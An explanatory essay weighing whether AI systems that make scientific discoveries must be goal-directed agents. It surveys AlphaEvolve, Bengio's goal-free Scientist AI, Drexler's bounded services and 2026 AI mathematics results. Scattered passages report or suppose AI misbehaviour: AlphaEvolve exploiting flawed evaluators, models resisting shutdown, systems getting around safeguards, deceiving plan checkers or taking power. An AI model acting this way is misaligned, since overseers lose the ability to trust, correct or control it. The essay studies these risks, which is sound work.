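AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, nobody had beaten Strassen's 49 in ordinary arithmetic with a method that also works on blocks of larger matrices. The saving compounds with each round of blocks, so for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds take 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10 percent fewer. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and matched it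 for 38.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. One improvement was on the kissing number problem, the problem of finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

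*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) extended the tests to 67 problems, including many on which AlphaEvolve fell short. The researchers usually had it write search programs instead of answers. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and was scored on the best answer it found. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of possibilities.

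The language model in a narrow search system may not need to be very good. On one problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. It needed about twice as many calls as a much more expensive model. On a harder problem, though, the small model couldn't produce the most elaborate constructions.

Others have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. Google has also turned AlphaEvolve into a product, which left private preview in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement.

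Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses in many fields. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. It suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. It also improved a model for electricity grids, raising the share of cases in which the model finds workable solutions from 14 percent to over 88 percent. The company chose these successes, so they show how widely the method applies but not how often it fails.

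AlphaEvolve is much broader than AlphaTensor because it can work on almost any problem whose answers a computer can run and score. On other problems, it has no score to improve. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* still calls it a "specialized" agent.

### The reply at full strength

These cases show that a system can make a discovery if it has a generator that occasionally produces a good candidate and a test that can identify it. The system doesn't need broad competence or goals of its own.

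Simple probability explains why a poor generator can be enough. If each candidate has a chance p of being a discovery, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one discovery in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the generator produces a discovery once in 100,000 tries. A person who reads 100 of its suggestions has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing one. A computer that tests a million suggestions from the same generator has a chance above 99.99 percent of finding one.

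Real searches get better results by building each round on the last. When Novikov and colleagues instead gave the language model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse. A long series of small improvements can reach an answer that the model would almost never produce in one step, so the final result looks much more inspired than any of the steps.

The same process can look like deliberate cheating. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in their evaluators. For example, an evaluator meant to check that a function is positive everywhere might test it at only a limited number of points, so a function that dips below zero between them would pass. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the loop keeps whatever scores well and a flawed evaluator can score a false answer above a true one.

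A discovery by a narrow search system is very weak evidence of general agency. Someone who sees only the final result could easily overestimate the system, as the *Times* arguably did in 1996.

### Where the reply runs out

The explanation applies only where testing is fast and reliable. FunSearch typically used 150 processors to evaluate programs. At one second per test, they can evaluate a million candidates in under two hours. A laboratory running day-long experiments one at a time would need more than 2,700 years to test as many. A better generator would require far fewer candidates, but testing even 3,000 would take the laboratory about eight years.

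Most of science is closer to the laboratory case. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, and note that computers can simulate or automate only some experiments in the natural sciences. A good evaluator for one problem also doesn't carry over to the next. *EPOCH* (2026), which describes another search system, calls these specialized tests "essential rather than interchangeable".

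People also have to supply the question, and how much work this takes varies. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but other people had already defined the mathematical quantities they were working with. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who spent many months adjusting their goals and scoring rules before AlphaEvolve gave them valid solutions. The experts often found out what they wanted only after seeing what their first scoring rules rewarded.

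Even a small hint from an expert can help. On one problem about sets of points in a finite grid, AlphaEvolve at first found only mediocre constructions. The researchers then told it the size of the best known construction, but not how to build it. AlphaEvolve immediately got much closer to that size and eventually matched it. Georgiev and colleagues found that experts in a problem always got better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. So some of the ability behind these discoveries comes from the people who set up the search.

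This supports the skeptics' reply for AlphaEvolve but makes it harder to extend to other systems. The search loop wouldn't explain the success of a model that chose its own question, or that reached a result in a few attempts with no exact test to guide it. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but needed too much time and effort, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress requires a deep new insight. FunSearch's record therefore can't show that a system without broad ability could make that deeper kind of discovery.

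AlphaEvolve also has a broad generator, Google's general-purpose language model Gemini, which can write essays and answer questions about history. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* attributes the useful changes Gemini proposes to the code, algorithms and mathematics it was trained on. Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve performs better with larger language models, and it needs far fewer tries. Its discoveries are therefore better evidence of what its language model can do, even though the complete system only optimizes the scores it is given.

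A narrow system can also be dangerous without any agency, since someone could misuse it by writing an evaluator that rewards toxicity.

The most serious problem for the skeptics is that a search system can speed up AI development without being an agent. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation. This one did a matrix multiplication used constantly in training Gemini. Gemini itself proposed the changes, and the evaluator measured the kernel's running time on Google's own chips. AlphaEvolve found a way of dividing up the work that made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the version experts had designed, which shortened Gemini's entire training by 1 percent.

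These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so no improvement to it could have saved much more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1 percent. Tripling training efficiency, the yearly gain in Anthropic's example of normal progress, would take about 110. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing power. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that these gains took months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

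Some later gains were larger. By May 2026, the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, according to Google DeepMind. Google's chip designers were using it regularly on the next generation of AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also taken two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, while a similar effort by people had taken months.

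AI engineering suits this method unusually well because a computer can measure speed, memory use and prediction error automatically. Premise 3 of the argument for alarm could therefore start to come true through tools that have no general agency. But as long as engineers have to choose each target and write each evaluator, their time limits how many of these gains they can make.

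## Does open-ended science require a goal-directed agent?

In open-ended science, nobody can specify every target and test in advance, so someone or something has to keep deciding what to try next. If only a goal-directed system can do this, we can learn little from narrow search programs about what an artificial scientist would be like, and such a scientist could be dangerous no matter how fast AI progresses.

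A system is goal-directed if it tends to bring about a particular outcome and changes what it does when something gets in the way. Goal-directedness comes in degrees and doesn't require feelings or awareness. A thermostat has a little, because it turns up the heating when a room cools, but it can't close an open window as a person who wants a warm room would.

### The case that it does

Barnett and Gillen, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the most detailed case. They consider an AI that speeds up research about thirtyfold, which means it does about 97 percent of the work.

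They start from how people specify research. A cake recipe lists actions, while "bake me a cake" names an outcome and leaves the actions to the baker. Nobody can write the recipe for curing cancer, but anyone can describe success: the treatment removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. Barnett and Gillen express the idea of an outcome goal as

I(A; g | S) ≤ ε

where A is what the system does early on, S is the later state of the world, g is whether the system achieved the goal, and ε is a small number. I is mutual information, the amount that learning one thing tells us about another. The formula therefore means that once we know how things turned out, knowing what the system did tells us almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. A rule such as "never lie" is different, because to judge whether someone kept it we have to look at the actions.

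This definition doesn't distinguish dangerous systems from others, since FunSearch's evaluator also scores only the finished set of points, not how the program built it. Barnett and Gillen's argument depends more on their next premise, that the obstacles in research are new and varied.

A system would need no goal if engineers could list every obstacle beforehand and store a response to each, but research often runs into obstacles that nobody has listed. A system that has only stored responses gets stuck on these, while one that has some representation of the outcome can work out a way around them. This also saves computation, because the system solves only the problems it meets. For Barnett and Gillen, acting for a goal consists in this ability to get around unforeseen obstacles, however the system works internally. We should expect a system that has got around a hundred obstacles to a cure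 to get around the next similar one, and a safeguard can also be an obstacle.

Their third premise is that hard science requires learning things that were not available in training. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling for calculations that are otherwise too hard. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley could work out how nerves carry signals because some squid have nerve fibers wide enough to hold an electrode. Nobody could have known at the start to teach such facts and skills. A person could choose what the AI should learn next, but would need to understand the problem about as well as the AI does, which would slow the work down.

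The last premise is that training on behavior only loosely determines a system's goals. Suppose developers penalize a system for tampering with the program that checks its answers. The system may come to reject cheating, or it may come to believe, falsely, that cheating never works. It would behave the same way in training in either case, but a system with the false belief may start to cheat once it learns that cheating can work. Similarly, an AI that learns to run a factory may come to value influence over the employees for its own sake, because influence kept helping it run the factory. Since many goals are consistent with the same behavior in training, Barnett and Gillen think training is unlikely to produce the intended one.

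Their conclusion applies only to AI built by current methods and to very large projects, such as the Apollo program or the Human Genome Project. They don't claim that a safe artificial scientist is impossible. They think an AI can safely do easier work, such as writing fairly simple code. In 2024 they wrote that such an AI would lack the skills to speed up research dramatically, such as designing novel experiments or seeing patterns in data and drawing the right conclusions. Since then, Robin has proposed experiments and a Claude agent has noticed the unexplained repeats in viral DNA, which makes that boundary less clear.

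Barnett and Gillen's list of large projects includes proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took Andrew Wiles about seven years. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Either that system is goal-directed in their sense, at least while it works on a proof, or a task of this size doesn't require goal-directedness. The first is plausible, since a long proof involves many failed attempts and ways around them. But the goal of finding a valid proof can be satisfied on paper, and the argument ends in catastrophe only if the system's goals also extend to the world outside the task. Success at mathematics is weak evidence that they do.

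### Choosing topics and staying on target

At the end of 2023, the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis argued that individual discoveries matter less than whether an AI can run the whole cycle of research. In that cycle, the AI meets a problem it can't solve, works out what it needs to learn, designs research to learn it, applies the findings and goes on to the next problem. When someone pointed out that DeepMind had just found 2.2 million new crystals, Ruthenis replied that people had chosen the project and would decide what to do with the results.

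Ruthenis compared using language models for discovery to generating random text and publishing only the pages that happen to contain an important proof. Language models produce much better candidates, but Ruthenis thought the person who directs the model and picks the result does the decisive part of the research. Ruthenis doubted that language models could stay on target while choosing new topics and building on their own findings, which would require goal-directed reasoning. If people had to make those choices, research would stay too slow to lead to a loss of control.

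When asked what would change this view, Ruthenis described an AI that runs into an unsolved mathematical problem while writing software. It recognizes the problem, develops several layers of new theory, tests the theory, and finishes a working program. Systems would have to do this routinely and in most fields, without special preparation by people. The proofs of 2026 are more than difficult enough for this test, but they answer questions that people posed, so they don't show that a system would notice for itself when it needs new mathematics.

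To choose topics, a system needs some standard for what is worth pursuing, and it has to apply that standard consistently for months. The standard may not have to be a goal about the world. It could instead be a rule for picking the experiment the system would learn the most from.

Another researcher began with a stronger version of Ruthenis's view and gave it up. In November 2022, this researcher expected any AI that could form hypotheses, design experiments and evaluate the results to be goal-directed and situationally aware, meaning that it would know what it is and what situation it is in. The researcher started a project to study such models but never found a good reason to single out science rather than cooking, since following a recipe also takes continuity and the ability to cope when something goes wrong. The researcher concluded that science is probably not computationally special.

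That is a good reason to doubt that science as such produces agency. It is a weaker objection to Barnett and Gillen's argument, which applies to any long task full of new obstacles, possibly including running a restaurant for ten years. The researcher wasn't reassured either, and concluded that scientific output can be dangerous by itself. It was also too late, the researcher decided, to keep AI scientists ignorant of the human world, because language models have already been trained on text from the internet.

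### Would a scientist also be good at taking power?

In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated this question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Ngo observed that evolution had optimized human brains very little for science, yet people like Einstein still excelled at it. This suggested to him that an AI as good at science as Einstein would be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, which is closer to what people evolved to do. There could then be a period in which AI systems do excellent science but can't seize power.

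Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. It selected people for tasks such as making stone tools and outwitting one another, and the same abilities later took them to the Moon. So he expected a mind that could do great science to be good at much else. The researcher who gave up the idea that science has a special status agreed with him, and compared science and taking power to driving red cars and driving blue cars.

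Ngo's argument requires only that scientific skill and the ability to take power develop at different times. Specialized programs such as AlphaFold show that some scientific skill can develop alone, but general models offer less support for the argument. OpenAI's Astra writes mathematical proofs and also reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Taking power would require far more than hacking, but hacking would help, and Astra developed that ability together with its mathematical skill.

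### Research by many bounded services

Ngo and Yudkowsky mostly discussed single minds. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler questions whether research needs one. He discusses a MIRI example in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and the system steals resources and kidnaps test subjects because nobody ruled that out.

Drexler thinks this is an unnatural way to automate medicine. Biomedical research consists of very different jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modeling cells, reviewing proposals and allocating money. Separate AI systems could do each job, even at a superhuman level. Each would have a limited task, and none would be assigned to cure cancer. People would oversee experiments on patients, as law and ethics already require, and other AI systems would point out the parts of a plan that the overseers would probably object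 to.

Drexler describes engineering design in the same way. One component discusses the client's wishes, another turns them into specifications, and a third generates designs and tests them in simulation. Together they plan, but none has the job of improving itself or bringing the world into some preferred state. A single all-purpose agent would need to do the same work internally, so he doesn't think building one would reduce the work.

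Human science already works roughly like this, which is good evidence that division of labor can produce discoveries. But it depends on people who notice when a problem belongs to no department. If people also do this for AI services, they limit the project's speed. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work thirty times faster and people do the other 10 percent at the old pace. The project takes 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13 of the original time, so it runs about 7.7 times faster. If an AI coordinator takes over instead, it has to respond to obstacles that no service was built for, and it starts to resemble the system that Barnett and Gillen describe.

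Drexler's partial answer is that some services would build new services. He also accepts that people could use the services to build dangerous agents, and that more research is needed on how to prevent agent-like behavior from emerging.

### Bengio's scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes instead to build one general system with great intelligence and no goals. His group described this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). According to the paper, dangerous agency requires intelligence, means of acting on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. The Scientist AI would have no preferences and could only report probabilities.

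It would do research in a cycle. From the data so far, it computes how probable various theories are, favoring those that fit the data and are short. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The system then proposes experiments, favoring those with a high expected information gain:

gain = H(T) − E[H(T | o)]

Here H(T) is the current uncertainty, in bits, about which theory is true, and E[H(T | o)] is the average uncertainty that would remain after seeing the outcome o.

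Suppose two theories of how a drug works are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If both theories predict the same result for an experiment, its gain is zero. If one theory gives a 90 percent chance of a positive result and the other gives 10 percent, the gain is about 0.53 bits, so this experiment is much more useful. People carry it out, add the result to the data, and the cycle starts again.

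This is a real answer to Ruthenis, because it is a rule for choosing what to do next without referring to a desired state of the world. But a system that seeks information could find it useful to interfere with the sources of that information. The 2025 paper suggests avoiding this problem by having the system evaluate experiments in a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect. Information gain also has to be about something, so someone has to decide which theories are worth telling apart, and that decision is a large part of what makes research open-ended.

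The argument for the system's safety is now more formal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose that training should never reward a predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. The training data would also record "someone wrote X" separately from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write, including their goals and lies, without imitating it. Their main result has the form

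P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Predictors that do about equally well in training form a group. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favors some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and they expect C to be modest because nothing in training rewards the harm. Both are assumptions, and the paper measures neither number. It also lists requirements for the system that separates claims from facts, but doesn't give a finished algorithm. The result doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor or agents built on top of one.

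Bengio co-leads LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), published in July, proposes experiments to test these assumptions and describes agentic extensions as current research. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April, reports that Bengio believes the same predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

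No working Scientist AI exists yet, so the proposal is only an argument that a goal-free scientist could exist. It is also compatible with Barnett and Gillen's paper, whose title begins "Without Fundamental Advances", because a working Scientist AI would be such an advance.

### A machine that only prints plans

Suppose a system can only print research plans. Biologists ask it for a cure for a disease and carry out whatever it prints. Does anything here pursue a goal, and if so, what?

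If a machine prints one research plan and receives no results, the biologists have to find another way when a step fails. They are the ones pursuing the goal, while the machine only supplies information, as a very good textbook would.

Now suppose the biologists type in their results every evening, and the machine prints the next day's instructions. When the fourth step fails, the machine finds another way to proceed. We could replace the biologists with careful technicians who know no biology. If the project still gets past unexpected obstacles, then the machine and the people were pursuing the goal as one system all along, with the machine directing the work. Barnett and Gillen describe an AI that tells its overseers what to train it on next, and call this "using the human as a puppet", though they grant that people could still refuse something obviously harmful.

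The faster research must go, the closer real overseers come to the technicians' position. Barnett and Gillen consider an assistant that does four hours of research at a time and then reports to a person. For a thirtyfold speedup, a researcher with a 12-hour day must get 360 hours of work from it, or 90 tasks, which leaves eight minutes to understand each result and assign the next task. Erasing the assistant's memory after each task would make it safer, but it would then spend most of its four hours catching up. If it keeps its memory, it can plan across tasks, so the four-hour limit no longer restricts it much.

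Even so, a system can steer a project without having the goal of making it happen. A chess program that prints the best move doesn't try to persuade anyone to play it. Drexler shows how to preserve this distinction in an AI adviser. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if people carry it out. They accept it 30 percent of the time when the machine describes it honestly, and 90 percent of the time when it hides the risks. If developers optimize the machine for results, honesty scores 0.3 × 100 = 30 and deception scores 0.9 × 100 = 90. If they optimize it for the plan's value given that people accept it, both score 100, so deception has no advantage. But Drexler warns that competition may still favor the advisers people find most appealing.

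His method removes a reason to manipulate people, but it doesn't make the plans safe. A plan could cure the disease and poison a river because nobody ruled that out, even if the machine has no goal of getting anyone to follow the plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges a similar problem with the Scientist AI. If people ask it for plans of action, some dangers of goal-directed systems could return, because picking plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximizing a reward, and a system given a difficult goal and a safety rule may search for loopholes. The paper proposes using another copy of the system as a guardrail, which would estimate each plan's chance of causing harm and block the plan if that chance is too high.

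A planner can produce a harmful plan without wanting to affect the world. But it would not deceive the people who check its plans unless it had something like that desire, and such deception would make a harmful plan much harder to catch.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern argued in a 2016 essay that systems which only advise, often called tool AIs, won't stay that way, because an agent that can act is worth more to its owner than a tool whose advice someone else has to carry out. Gwern also argued that agents become better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem will learn more than one limited to what people give it. This applies strongly to science, where choosing what to look at is much of the skill.

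The industry has since developed as Gwern expected. Companies now use agents for research, as in Anthropic's enzyme search. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio called the commercial pressure to automate work "irresistible".

Drexler would answer that the pressure to give AI control varies by task. AI control is valuable where decisions must be made in seconds, as in missile defense or financial trading, but strategic decisions can be made more slowly. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people can choose among them without losing much. This argument seems right for a government choosing a research program, but less convincing for the thousands of small choices that a thirtyfold speedup would require.

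Bengio and colleagues answer that a system can be active even if its predictor has no goals. Separate code, which people can inspect, could search databases or run simulations and pass the results to the predictor. But they rule out training the predictor on the consequences of its own actions, because this would bring back the pressure toward hidden goals. Gwern had that kind of training in mind as one source of skill. If it makes AI systems much better at science, developers who accept Bengio's restriction will have weaker systems.

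Gwern's argument is about incentives, so it would hold even if science didn't require agents. A safe method does little to reduce risk if nobody uses it. But incentives can change, and Bengio's group hopes that if a goal-free system could provide many of the benefits, countries would find it easier to agree to limit other systems.

### What would settle the dispute

Drexler denies that a project defined by its outcome needs a single system that pursues that outcome. Bengio accepts that current training produces unintended goals, but denies that finding good theories and experiments requires preferences. Ngo doubts that a system good at science would be equally good at taking power. Barnett, Gillen, Ruthenis and Yudkowsky think the essential skill is overcoming new obstacles over a long period, and that this skill is much the same whether the obstacle is a failed experiment or a human overseer.

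Researchers could test part of this disagreement by giving the same months-long project to a single agent with a lasting memory and to a set of limited services, then counting how many unforeseen obstacles each overcomes without expert help. Replacing the experts with technicians partway through would show how much the experts had been steering the work. If the services kept up with the agent, that would cast serious doubt on Barnett and Gillen's central premise. Drexler's would be in similar doubt if the services stalled whenever a problem fell outside all of their tasks.

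A test of Bengio's proposal would compare a predictor trained his way with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, using the same computing power, to see which proposes more useful experiments. Bengio and colleagues also suggest comparing models that do equally well in training, to see whether any information available to the training process predicts which are dangerous. If it does, C could be large, which would make their guarantee weak.

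The hardest thing to test is how far a system's goals extend. Researchers could have a safeguard block a task, for example by denying a system access to data it needs, and see whether it reports the problem or gets around the restriction. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which some leading models resisted being shut down before finishing a task. A system that has learned to recognize tests might behave well only during them, so good behavior would be weaker evidence than bad behavior.

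## Discoveries by general AI models, and what they show

For years, the skeptics' best examples of machine discovery came from programs built for one kind of problem. In 2026, general-purpose language models surpassed those programs. Within about six months, models of the kind people use to write software settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, including one open since 1859. These results are the best test so far of premise 2 in the argument for alarm, which holds that the ability to make such discoveries extends to AI research.

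### Spanning trees and two-message proofs

Suppose a company wants to link several towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. Computer scientists call the cheapest set of links that connects all the towns a minimum spanning tree. If A–B costs 1, B–C costs 2, A–C costs 3 and C–D costs 4, the company should build everything except A–C, for a total of 7.

A simple method goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that would close a loop. But sorting the links takes longer than reading them, and researchers wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The best method without randomness came very close, taking about n × α(n) steps for a network of size n, where α grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network a computer could ever store. Another method ran in linear time but relied on random choices. The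 computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that finding a linear method without randomness remained a huge open problem for decades. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years on it.

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. People had posed the exact question long before, and Astra supplied the idea for solving it that everyone else had failed to find.

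AI's part is harder to judge in another result from the same weeks, about interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier with ordinary computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power but may be lying. Researchers had known since 2000 that if the two exchange quantum messages, three are enough to prove anything a longer conversation could. They also knew that such conversations can prove the answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Liu (2026), in *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems*, showed that one message from the verifier and one reply from the prover are enough, a result written as QIP(2) = PSPACE.

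Liu starts with an early-1990s method for checking a long logical formula in T rounds, each of which replaces one claim with a simpler one. An earlier quantum proof checked that each round followed from the one before. Liu instead combines all the rounds into a single random procedure. If the formula is true, some choice of inputs makes every output of the procedure equally likely. If it is false, the outputs are at least 1/(32(T+1)²) away from that even distribution for any choice of inputs. This gap is small, but it shrinks slowly enough as T grows that running many copies of the test in parallel gives a reliable answer.

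The construction is clever, and most of its parts are decades old. In a blog post of November 25, Aaronson called the paper AI-assisted, which could mean that AI did anything from checking the algebra to supplying the central idea, so the label is little evidence of what AI can do alone. He also said that the paper would have been a top result of 2025, and that he had almost forgotten it within days. Less famous work now relies on the same models. For example, *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) includes two theorems whose ideas were developed in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra.

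### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function begins as an endless sum,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. These points form the critical line. If he was right, the number of primes up to x never strays much further than √x from a simple estimate. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the figures for one million: 78,498 primes, against an estimate of about 78,627. The error is 129, and √x is 1,000.

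In August 2026 the software developer Jarred Sumner set Claude, Anthropic's general model, to work on the hypothesis. Claude failed, but the attempt produced a proof that at least about two thirds of the zeros in any high range lie on the critical line. Anthropic calls this an unintended byproduct of the request. Claude volunteered to write up the proof and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The resulting paper (Claude, 2026) credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the work. Two Anthropic mathematicians independently rederived the argument. Like the Claude agent that noticed odd repeats in viral DNA, the model recognized something worth reporting that nobody had asked for.

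The full proof came on November 20 from Levent Alpöge, one of those two mathematicians. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes at length from the first-hand account, a four-page note. Alpöge built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method counts how many times an expression vanishes at the same point, which requires a kind of calculus that doesn't exist for whole numbers. Alpöge had seen two very different ideas work together in a toy version of the problem and steered toward a setting where they might work again. A chain of transformations called theta lifts replaced Stepanov's step. For a sum of length X over the primes, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, so a sum of length one million needs a thousand links. Alpöge thinks this proposal alone will astonish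 mathematicians.

Alpöge wrote that, near the end, Claude "far outpaced me". The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* cites a footnote in which he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them might make no sense.

The proof was joint work between Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge chose the line of attack, and he was unusually well prepared. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) reports that he told an interviewer after college that his dream was to solve this problem. His expertise could explain why he succeeded where Sumner got only a partial result, but so could his use of an internal version of Claude, reported in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), or the three more months of other people's results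 he had to build on. Two cases are too few to separate these causes.

There is much less doubt about whether the proof is correct. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it with several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the procedure. Lean can't check whether the statement being proved is really the Riemann Hypothesis, but two other tools confirmed that it matched the standard version. Datta reports that another team has since cut the code to about 76,000 lines.

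### Hundreds of results, mostly from one prompt each

OpenAI's October 6 release is better evidence that general models can make discoveries on their own than a single proof, which might be due to luck or a gifted partner. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, all from the unreleased general model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt, with computing equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Solving Navier–Stokes had taken a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars. The prompt did little to guide the work. One line, reproduced in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), told the model to resolve the problem in full even if it was "open".

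FunSearch, by contrast, needed about a million programs and a score to guide it. The model surely dropped many ideas during its three hours, but it had no score for a half-finished proof, so it must have been good at choosing which ideas to keep.

OpenAI chose what to publish. In August, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had complained in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* that the company gave "a numerator without a denominator" for an earlier set of ten results. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had acknowledged that Astra also failed on other major problems. Marcus suspected that the real advance might be in finding which problems can be solved by a certain kind of search and checking.

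In October OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published group of results. It still hasn't said which ones the model couldn't solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes. That makes it hard to tell how broad the model's ability is, and Marcus's suspicion about its limits could be right. But luck can't explain such a success rate on problems that had stumped specialists.

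Marcus also pointed out that Alpöge had reproduced about half of the August results within 24 hours using Anthropic's Fable, a model already on sale. Marcus took this as a sign that Astra was not a major advance. It also suggests that general models as a class have this ability, rather than only one company's special system, although knowing that a problem has a solution is a considerable hint. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) adds that mathematicians working with Meta's Muse Spark solved five open problems in an ordinary chat window.

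In November, Anthropic and OpenAI got the same major result within hours of each other. For a 2-by-2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large tables are quick to compute. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that permanents are not, meaning that any formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications that computes them must grow faster than every fixed power of n, the number of rows. Anthropic released a proof on November 23 that the circuit's size must be at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI followed with a slightly weaker bound, exp((log n)^(5/4)). The two proofs look similar to Aaronson. Both end with diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field.

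Not all the October papers have held up. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. At that point, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, which a computer can check. The three withdrawn papers had none, so people still have to check the proofs that lack one.

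### A laboratory as the evaluator

General models have also begun to run experiments through robots. Early in 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. People set the goal of making a protein more cheaply in mixtures of cell parts, without living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, machines prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After about 36,000 reactions, the protein cost around 40 percent less to make.

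Robots working in parallel greatly extend what search can do outside a computer. But this is the same search loop, with a laboratory in place of the automatic test. The system made many attempts to optimize one number, and a specialized optimizer might have done as well. Although a general model generated the attempts, this is the weakest evidence here for open-ended ability.

### What remains of the skeptical reply

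| Result | System | Who chose the question | How people or programs checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper protein production | GPT-5 with laboratory robots | The companies | Laboratory measurements |
| Two thirds of the zeta zeros | Claude | A developer, who had asked for more | Lean and two mathematicians |
| OpenAI's October results | Unreleased general model | OpenAI, mostly from known open problems | Lean for under half |
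| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Anthropic model inside a research system | A researcher, from a 2008 conjecture | Lean and outside experts |
| Riemann hypothesis | Internal version of Claude | Alpöge, from an 1859 conjecture | Lean, with several checkers |
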